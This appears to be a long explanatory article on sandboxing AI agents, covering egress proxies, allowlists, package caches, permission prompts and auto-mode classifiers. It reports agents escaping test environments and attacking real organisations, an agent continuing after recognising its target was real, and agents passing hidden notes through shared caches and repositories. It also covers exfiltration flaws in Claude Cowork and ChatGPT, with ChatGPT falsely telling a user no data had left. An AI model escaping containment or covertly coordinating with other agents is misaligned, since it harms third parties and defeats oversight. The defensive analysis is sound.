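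Some tasks require actions that could do harm, such as deleting a database. Codex always asks for approval before using a connected tool that its developer has marked as destructive, which helps if the label is accurate. But sending an email destroys nothing, so the label would not necessarily cover emailing the stolen contract.

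## How much network access to allow

The confidential contract in the last example could reach a stranger only because the sandbox could contact an email service. On a machine with no network connection, an agent that follows a malicious instruction can damage the files it has, but it can't send them anywhere. However, the lack of a connection also prevents agents from installing a missing library or looking up an exchange rate.

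Network rules matter most when no other safeguard detects the mistake. In the phishing exercise, Claude Code sent cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic concluded that only the agent's environment could have stopped the theft. Limits on file access could have kept the credentials out of the agent's reach, and limits on outbound traffic could have blocked the upload no matter who requested it.

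### Four settings

Suppose an analyst gives a hosted agent her company's sales figures and asks for a chart, a forecast, the totals in euros at today's rate, and a comparison with prices on competitors' websites. The forecast needs a library that isn't installed in the sandbox.

Without network access, the agent can draw the chart and do any other work that needs only the uploaded file and the installed software. Alpert (2025) praised a similar default in Codex, which kept commands on a developer's laptop from using the network or writing outside the project's folder. No program in such a sandbox can send the sales figures out directly, though the harness still sends the model whatever the agent prints. The provider risks little beyond wasted computing time.

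Letting the sandbox install packages makes the forecast possible. It shows the public registry's operator which packages the project uses, and the sandbox could send much more information to a registry that accepts uploads. Installing a package can also run code supplied by its author, so the provider is running code from strangers as well as from the model.

Homebrew, a package manager for Mac and Linux, has begun to separate these two risks. Nesbitt (2026), who helps maintain Homebrew, explains in *Package Manager Sandboxing* that the project is splitting installation into a download phase and an offline install phase. A malicious installer then has no connection to use. But the software still has to run afterwards, and Homebrew warns in its release notes that sandboxing "cannot make untrusted software safe to run". In the analyst's sandbox, the forecasting library runs next to her sales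 figures, so the network setting still matters after installation.

She needs an allowlist that includes a central bank's website to get the euro totals. Her data could then leave through any listed site that accepts it. A customer who adds an unsafe site has made her own choice, but many customers probably keep the provider's default list and assume somebody has vetted it.

The price comparison needs nearly unrestricted internet access, because she can't list every competitor's website in advance. With that access, the agent could send her data anywhere. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* points out that an agent that legitimately holds secrets and has internet access can leak them without leaving its sandbox.

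Open access also lets an agent harm people who have nothing to do with the task. It might overload a small shop's website, break into a server or publish malicious software. The victim sees traffic from the provider's addresses and will probably complain to the provider first. The provider's terms may make the customer pay for the damage, but the victim never agreed to them.

| Setting | What it adds for the analyst | Where her data could go | What the provider may have to answer for |
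|---|---|---|---|
| No network | The chart | Nowhere directly | Little beyond its own computing bill |
| Package installation only | The forecast | Package registries | Malicious packages that run in the sandbox or that an agent uploads |
| Allowlist | The totals in euros | Any listed site that accepts data | Unsafe sites on its default list |
| Open internet | Competitors' prices | Anywhere | Attacks, spam and other harm to outsiders |

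### Free computing power

Any sandbox gives its user a processor and some memory at the provider's expense. Users can't easily exploit these on a large scale without network access, because they have to collect each result through the conversation. A sandbox with network access can mine cryptocurrency, send spam or take part in an attack on a website, and one person with many free accounts can run many sandboxes at once.

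Limits on each session reduce the waste. Willison recorded that when Deno launched its hosted sandbox, each one had two processors and up to 4 gigabytes of memory, and a session could last up to 30 minutes. One session could use at most one processor-hour. If a free service had the same limits, someone with 1,000 accounts could get 1,000 processor-hours by starting one session on each, so the provider also has to control how many accounts a person can open. Deno faces less risk because it charges customers for processor time.

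Charging doesn't help if a customer leaves the sandbox open to everyone. In July 2026, Akshat Bubna, chief technology officer of the cloud company Modal, told Reuters that a customer had published a service that let anyone on the internet run code in the customer's sandboxes without logging in. An OpenAI agent that had escaped from its test environment used the service. In a statement that Willison quotes, Bubna said that Modal's platform and isolation "were not compromised in anyway". This defence is correct but limited. Isolation protects Modal's other customers from the code in a sandbox, but it doesn't control who sends the code or protect the code's targets.

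### How egress control handles a request

Suppose the analyst's allowlist contains the central bank's website, and the agent writes a program to fetch today's exchange rate.

The program can't connect to the bank directly because the provider gives the sandbox only one route out, to a proxy. Programs can't bypass the proxy, and an agent with root access can't switch it off because it runs outside the sandbox.

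The proxy checks the site's name against the allowlist. If the name isn't there, it refuses the connection and records the attempt. The program receives an error, which the agent can report to the analyst. In the external sandboxes that Willison helped build, the developer can see recent requests on a web page and change the allowlist while the sandbox is running.

Allowlist entries that cover a whole group of addresses need care. Many hosting companies give each customer an address that ends in the company's domain, so a rule that allows every address with that ending allows all of those customers' sites, including any that an attacker sets up.

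If the site's name is on the list, a simple proxy passes the encrypted traffic along without reading it. The proxy can detect which site the program contacted, but not which page it requested or whether it uploaded a file. A stricter proxy decrypts the request, as a credential proxy does, and can then allow downloads but not uploads, or allow only one account. This limits what a program can leak, but some leaks remain possible because even a request to read a page sends some text to the site.

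The bank's server then returns the exchange rate through the proxy. If the server redirects the program to another site instead, the proxy has to check that new request too. Otherwise an approved site could send the agent to an unapproved one.

### What an approved site lets the agent do

A simple allowlist controls which sites the sandbox can contact, but not what it does there. A large website has many functions, and approving the site for one of them usually allows the rest.

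Willison saw a harmless example when he asked Claude Code on the web to test a tool for running small virtual machines. Claude's sandbox was itself a virtual machine that couldn't start others, so Claude added a temporary job to the project on GitHub, and GitHub's computers ran the tests. GitHub offers this service for testing code, and Willison admired the solution. But it meant Claude could use GitHub to run programs as well as store them, and Anthropic's network rules don't apply on GitHub's machines.

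The same gap caused the leak from Claude Cowork, in which Claude uploaded a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account even though, Anthropic writes, "the sandbox worked perfectly". The allowlist had to include Anthropic's own address, but the servers there also store files for any customer with a valid key.

Anthropic's engineers now recommend treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning permission to use every function the agent can reach at that address. They had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, and Anthropic had allowed uploads to any Anthropic account by approving its own address.

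The fix was a second proxy that checks for the session's own token. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another site for the agent, because the agent could otherwise use the approved address to reach sites that aren't on the list.

Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine, which seems to contradict the usual advice. Its reason is that its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program, and the session's token can be identified only inside the virtual machine. The argument is reasonable, but an agent that gained root access in the virtual machine could presumably interfere with the proxy. The fix therefore stops a misled agent more reliably than one that has taken over its machine.

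An approved site also contributed to a flaw in ChatGPT that the security company Parameter Labs described in October 2026. ChatGPT displays small web apps in a restricted part of the page. The page accepted scripts from only a handful of domains, but one was YouTube, which had a function that could return a script of an attacker's choosing. Combined with other flaws, this could let an attacker steal private data from a signed-in user who opened a malicious ChatGPT link. OpenAI fixed the problem and paid a $5,000 bounty, which Willison thought a bit low for such a serious flaw. The restricted area was in the user's browser rather than on an agent's machine, but its list of approved domains had the same weakness.

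The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there. Its example is a gym's booking agent that had permission to call a service but no rule about whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying each permission to a person, an action, a resource and a condition. Writing such rules is much more work than listing domains. A provider can do it for its own service, as Anthropic did, but can hardly do it for every website a customer might need.

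### Sandboxes that were less isolated than their documentation

An overlooked connection can do more damage in a sandbox that supposedly has no network access than in one with an allowlist. Users with an allowlist know that some data can leave, but users who believe there is no network access have no reason to take precautions.

OpenAI described ChatGPT's data-analysis sandbox as unable to make direct outbound network requests, and ordinary attempts to connect did fail. But Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported that, until February 2026, data could still get out through a supporting service that the sandbox used in normal operation. OpenAI's description may have been literally true, since the data left indirectly, but most users would have understood it to mean that a program in the sandbox couldn't send their files to anyone.

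Check Point's researchers demonstrated the leak with a custom GPT that posed as a personal doctor. A test user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms. The GPT gave an ordinary-looking assessment, while the patient's name and the assessment went to the researchers' server. ChatGPT normally requires the user's approval before a GPT sends information to an outside service, but no approval request appeared. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT confidently answered that it had not.

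According to Check Point Research, the model assumed that the environment couldn't send data out, so it didn't treat the transfer as something to refuse or ask the user about. This mistake also disabled a second safeguard, the model's own check on outgoing data.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem on its own, and it had fully deployed a fix by 20 February, more than five weeks before the report appeared. The report describes a demonstration and names no real victims. A user could still have done little about the leak, because neither the documentation nor the model's answers gave any sign of it.

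Similar problems have affected other systems. In March 2026, Willison discussed a report on Snowflake's Cortex agent, which had run malicious software from the internet after reading hidden instructions in a code project. The cause was different, because Cortex had treated a dangerous command as safe to run without approval, and Snowflake has fixed it. In September, OpenAI paused further training runs of its newest internal model after catching an agent in contact with a remote chatbot, according to Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*

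After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude reached the real internet and broke into the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, it gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.

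The evaluation prompt had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the environment, had misunderstood each other, and the machines were online without either company knowing. The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic didn't discover it until late July.

As in ChatGPT, the open connection was more dangerous because the model wrongly believed it was offline. Claude's task in the tests was to break into a fictional company's systems, and because of this belief it mistook the real systems it found for part of the exercise. Anthropic acknowledges that a model that knew it was online might have behaved differently.

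The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, recognised that its target was real and continued, while the newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fairly describes how the models got online, but it doesn't fully explain why Opus 4.7 continued. Anthropic has since engaged METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate, initially for eight weeks.

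Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The rate is weak evidence of how well isolation worked in the other runs, because an agent won't reveal a connection if it never looks for one.

According to Anthropic, the two companies might have caught the mistake by testing every path to the internet before the evaluations began, monitoring the logs during the runs, or reviewing the transcripts and network records more thoroughly afterwards. Testing from inside the sandbox takes little effort, and a provider could refuse to start a task if any test connection succeeded. But such tests cover only the routes that their designers thought of. ChatGPT's sandbox, for example, would have passed a test of ordinary connections. The provider therefore also needs to monitor the traffic that leaves the host, including traffic from services it runs for the sandbox.

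### Package services shared between sandboxes

The service that supplies packages deserves particular attention because providers often treat package installation as a safe exception to a closed network. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) describes a common pattern of allowing access only to package sites, through a controlled proxy. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had gained internet access and entered Hugging Face's systems from a test environment whose network access was "constrained to the ability to install packages".

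A package proxy can reach both the sandbox and the internet, so it is part of the sandbox boundary even if the provider thinks of it as a convenience for developers. The provider has to patch and monitor it as carefully as the software that separates the sandbox from the host. It should also limit what the proxy itself can reach, in case an agent takes it over.

A provider may overlook that programmers use public registries to publish packages as well as download them. In one incident that Anthropic found, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public registry for Python. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Allowing only downloads would prevent this kind of harm and still let the agent install its libraries.

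Many package services also keep copies of what they download so that the next sandbox gets it faster. This shared cache connects sandboxes that are otherwise separate. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, describes in his essay of 30 September agents in isolated sandboxes that found they could leave instructions for each other in a shared package cache. The instructions changed the behavior of the agents that read them.

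Green compares this to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. An agent worm would need a message that takes control of any agent that reads it, and an agent that passes the message on. No code would have to escape from a sandbox, because each agent would use only a channel that its provider has allowed.

Green argues that email, Slack or a shared document could take the place of the package cache, and personal agents such as Muse could take the place of the test agents. These agents read other people's messages and write their own, often without their owner checking each one. He concludes that such agents have what a worm needs to spread, however well each one's sandbox works. OpenAI's alignment researchers have published evidence that models will pass on self-copying instructions, although Green notes that nobody has yet seen this happen outside a test.

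The first half of the argument is well supported. Agents have also used other shared places to communicate. In separate test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute, most of them with Anthropic's Mythos 5, agents used a public GitHub repository as what the institute called a shared "message board", according to the law firm Steptoe in *The agents that hacked Hugging Face left notes for each other*. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) mentions OpenAI agents that communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions on doing so.

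It is less certain that instructions would spread this way among personal agents. Agents in a company's tests often work on similar problems, so a note that helps one is likely to help another. Personal agents have different owners and tasks, and an instruction that arrives by email has to get past any filters the provider uses. But a worm doesn't need to succeed with every agent. If each infected agent sends the message to 50 others and it works on 4% of them, each infects two more on average and the worm keeps spreading. At 1%, every two infected agents infect only one more on average, and the worm soon dies out. These figures are invented, but they show that a moderately good filter could stop a worm even if it sometimes let the message through.

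Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Green. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek had taken a different view of the OpenAI incident in July, in a comment that Willison quotes. He thought that even a freely available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have escaped in most networks. He wrote that the incident was surprising "because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes". If he is right, better engineering would prevent many escapes, but Green's objection would remain because it applies to sandboxes that work as designed.

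The most practical defence is to stop agents from writing to places that other agents read. Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends granting read and write permissions separately, and controlling any channel through which an agent can leave data that persists. This is straightforward for a package cache, because a service outside the sandboxes can download and check the packages, and the sandboxes need only read access. A provider can also give each customer a separate cache, which uses more storage but removes the connection between customers.

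Email can't work this way, because the agent's owner wants it to send messages. Docker also suggests looking for suspicious patterns across many runs, since actions that seem reasonable one at a time can add up to an attack. A provider might notice that thousands of agents had begun to send nearly the same paragraph, but it would have to compare what different customers' agents write, and customers who chose a private sandbox may object.

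## When the agent works on the user's own computer

A coding agent on a developer's laptop normally runs commands under the developer's own account, so without further limits it can open any file the developer can. NVIDIA warns that such machines often hold source code, access tokens and keys to other systems, sometimes in the folder where the agent is working. If the agent deletes that folder or sends a key to a thief, the developer or their employer bears the loss. The provider's servers and other customers are unaffected because they don't share the laptop.

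The provider's main risks are damage to its reputation, legal claims and flaws in its client software, the program it supplies for the user's computer. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several vulnerabilities in Claude Code. Three of them let a downloaded project affect Claude Code before the developer had agreed to trust the project, because the program read the project's files while starting up. In the most straightforward case, the project could run its own code. Anthropic changed the program to wait for the developer's answer first.

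Keeping the client software private is even less realistic than hiding files in a hosted sandbox, since the user owns the disk. In January, simonw (2026), in *Linux Container Environment Report*, published what Claude Code found when he had it look through the installed Claude app, including how the app starts Cowork's virtual machine. (simonw is Willison's username on GitHub.)

### Approving one action at a time

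At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic thought this would work because most users were developers, who can read commands and already install software written by strangers several times a week.

Within weeks, users were tiring of the permission prompts. They accepted 93% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

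Users who approve nearly every request may still be reviewing them carefully. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed before starting work, so they evidently read some of what it shows them.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

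The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual. That doesn't explain why they got worse during the session, since the stakes stayed the same.

Many users also skip some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered a programming language, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

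Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt Claude more often. They watch where the work is going instead of checking each step. This takes less effort, but it depends on users noticing a mistake in time to stop it.

### Seatbelt, bubblewrap and 100 prompts

In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox that uses the laptop's own operating system. On a Mac it relies on Seatbelt, a part of macOS that attaches a set of rules to a program when the program starts. macOS then checks the program's attempts to open files or make connections against those rules. The same rules apply to any other program that the first one starts.

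On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap, a free tool that gives a command a restricted view of the machine. The command can change files only in certain folders, and its private network has no outside connection. On both systems, network requests must go through a proxy outside the sandbox, and the proxy checks each site's name.

The developer with the 29 February bug could let an agent fix it this way on her own laptop. The agent could edit the program and run its tests without asking her. If a test script tried to delete her holiday photos, the operating system would refuse. If the script tried to upload the project to an unfamiliar site, the proxy would hold the connection until she decided whether to allow it.

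Neither tool provides a second kernel, so a program that exploits a flaw in the laptop's kernel could escape, as it could from an ordinary container. In return, commands start with little delay.

The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic explains that a hijacked agent could send out the developer's keys if there were no network limits, and could escape the sandbox and gain network access if there were no file limits. The sandbox blocks changes to Claude Code's settings even inside the project folder, because a command that could edit them might grant itself more permissions.

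Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. For a developer who used to get 100 prompts and approve 93, the sum is:

prompts left = 100 × (1 − 0.84) = 16

approvals = 16 × 0.93 ≈ 15

She now approves about 15 actions and refuses one, while the other 84 run without her approval. At her old rate, she would have refused about six of those 84. She has traded those six refusals for limits on what all 84 can damage. This is a good trade if the actions can only harm files she can restore from an earlier version, but a poor one if the project folder holds the only copy of something.

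The approval rate may also change, because the remaining prompts are more likely to involve actions outside the boundary and she will probably be less tired when she reads them. But even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so her review of 16 prompts is still a weak safeguard if one of them is for a dangerous command.

### Defaults in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

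The 84% reduction helps only people who use the sandbox, and Anthropic leaves it off by default in Claude Code. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Codex applies one automatically in its default mode. The code editor Zed also sandboxes its agent's terminal by default. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a recommended mode that sandboxes shell commands when possible. In that mode, a classifier, which is a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, reviews most of the rest.

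| Default | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off | On | On when the command can run in it |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders |
| What they can read | Nearly the whole disk, including files that hold credentials | Files in general; the user can block chosen ones | Files outside the project too; the user can restrict this |
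| Network access in the sandbox | No sites until someone approves them | None | A built-in list of nearly 100 entries |
| Who reviews requests to go further | A classifier, on most plans | The user | A classifier |

Codex has the strictest network default. Cursor's is more convenient because its list of allowed sites covers the usual package registries, but the list also includes GitHub and other sites that accept uploads, so data could leave through one of them. In October, Cursor added a setting that requires the user's approval before the agent reads anything outside the project. Codex recommends read-only access for folders without version history, where a bad edit may be impossible to undo.

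All three products let the agent ask to run a command outside the sandbox when the restrictions keep it from working. This keeps the agent useful, but it brings back the problem of approval. In Claude Code, a developer can turn off these retries. If she leaves them on and bypasses permission checks, a retry can run outside the sandbox without anyone reviewing it.

Claude Code's sandbox also has gaps. It covers shell commands but not Claude's own file tools or the local programs that connect Claude to other software. On Windows, commands run outside the sandbox unless the developer uses Microsoft's built-in Linux system. Codex, by comparison, has a native Windows sandbox. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default. Anthropic advises developers who want one boundary around everything to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

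### Replacing the user's approval with a classifier

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have normally started in auto mode. A classifier reviews risky actions in the user's place and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. It receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the content of web pages and files, so these can't mislead it.

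The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester study, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only 6 that the classifier had allowed, so adding their reviews would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions.

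The classifier did worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 harmful actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to tidy up some work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite a project's history. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode could be worse for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends manual review for important changes to live systems.

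Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, since it says business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review. But there is strong evidence that ordinary users seldom catch a dangerous command, so relying on permission prompts alone looks like a poor default.

### The exercise of February 2026

Approval also fails when an attacker deceives the user first. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, an employee pasted the attacker's request into Claude Code, and Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

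Models can be much better at resisting instructions that don't come from the user. In July 2026, the outside evaluator Trajectory Labs tested Anthropic's newer models with attacks hidden in content the agent read. On average, 0.09% of attempts succeeded when permission checks were bypassed, and none succeeded in auto mode. The models and tasks differed from those in February, so the difference in results is only suggestive. But it fits Anthropic's explanation that its safeguards had nothing to detect in February because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

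An approval prompt would have gone to the employee who had already trusted the email, so only limits on files and network access could have stopped the theft. Claude Code's sandbox might not have been enough with its usual settings. Sandboxed commands can still read credential files unless the developer lists those files as protected. Connecting to a new site can trigger a permission prompt, which a deceived employee might well approve. A strict allowlist would have blocked the connection without a prompt. NVIDIA recommends that companies also keep a blocklist that employees cannot override, which would help if it included the attacker's server.

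Anthropic has since tightened auto mode so that its classifier should block the agent from sending secrets or private code to an outside destination, even when the user asks. That could stop a repeat of the exercise, but the classifier can still make mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

After the exercise, the team shared the working request on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive text string to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the request.

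### Cowork's virtual machine and chosen folders

Claude Cowork is for general office work, so Anthropic couldn't assume that its users understood shell commands. An office manager who wants Claude to sort invoices might be asked to approve a shell command that deletes every temporary file in a folder. This would make her responsible for the decision, even though she has no practical way to check whether the command would delete the invoices too.

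Anthropic responded by running commands in a full virtual machine. On the computer's disk, the machine can access only a folder the user chooses and Claude's own settings folder. Anthropic accepts that Claude could still damage the contents of the chosen folder, and designed the rest of the system to confine the damage to that folder until the user connects other services.

Cowork also offers three levels of access to a folder: reading only, reading and writing, and reading and writing without deletion. The office manager could put the invoices in a folder where Claude can edit files but not delete them. The manager would still need a backup, because Claude might enter a wrong amount. Company administrators can limit which folders employees may choose. A shortcut inside an approved folder can point to a file outside it, so the software has to follow each shortcut and check the location of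 the file it leads to.

A virtual machine takes longer to start than Claude Code's sandbox, and its boundary depends partly on the software that shares the folder with it. In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI reported a flaw that let Claude escape Cowork's local virtual machine and read other files on a Mac, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM*. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* reported that Anthropic partly mitigated the problem by making cloud execution the default, but people who kept running Cowork locally had to tighten their own settings.

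### What company security software cannot see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' laptops to watch running programs for signs of an attack and alert the security team. This software can monitor Claude Code's commands because they run as ordinary programs on the laptop. Cowork's local virtual machine appears as one large program, and the software can't monitor what runs inside it.

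If Claude installed a malicious package in that machine, the isolation would help protect the rest of the laptop, but it would also hide the package from the company's security software. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of Cowork's activity but concedes that these don't replace live monitoring. A security team might therefore learn of a data theft only after it had happened.

Records of Cowork's activity were also incomplete. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs or in the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of employees' Claude use. By September 2026 the Compliance API covered Cowork, but the audit log still did not, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026).

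### Who bears the risk

Harmonic Security reports that Cowork's sandbox has run by default on Anthropic's servers instead of the user's computer since July. Existing desktop customers could keep running it locally, but Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says that the newer version of Claude, which combines Cowork with chat, has no local option.

The move to the cloud makes Anthropic responsible for the machine again. Code that Claude writes there cannot reach the user's home or office network, and Anthropic deletes the environment when the session ends. But any local file that Claude opens now goes to Anthropic's servers, which may matter more to a law firm than the risk of a damaged folder. Through the desktop app, Claude can still work in folders the user has connected and, with permission, operate programs on the user's screen.

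Letting the agent operate the screen removes much of the protection. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that there is "no sandbox between Claude and what's on your screen". Claude can open, change or delete files outside the connected folders through any program the user has approved, and Cowork's usual request for permission before deleting a file does not apply. Users can block sensitive programs such as banking apps, but otherwise they depend on the model's judgement and their own attention.

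In the same guidance, Anthropic tells users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including messages, purchases and tasks that run while they are away. Anthropic clearly expects users to bear any loss, but a help page doesn't determine how a court would rule if a flaw in Anthropic's software caused it.

Anthropic took a similar position when the security company Armadin reported a way out of Cowork's sandbox on Windows. It replied within four days that the report did not qualify as a security issue because an attacker would already need the ability to run programs on the user's computer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). An attacker with that access can often read the user's files without Cowork's help, so the reply is reasonable, but it leaves users responsible for keeping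 attackers off their computers.

Organisations have to decide whether their members can handle that responsibility. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* reminds users that they are responsible for whatever Claude does for them. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* says that the university evaluated the product and disabled it for everyone in its Claude organisation.
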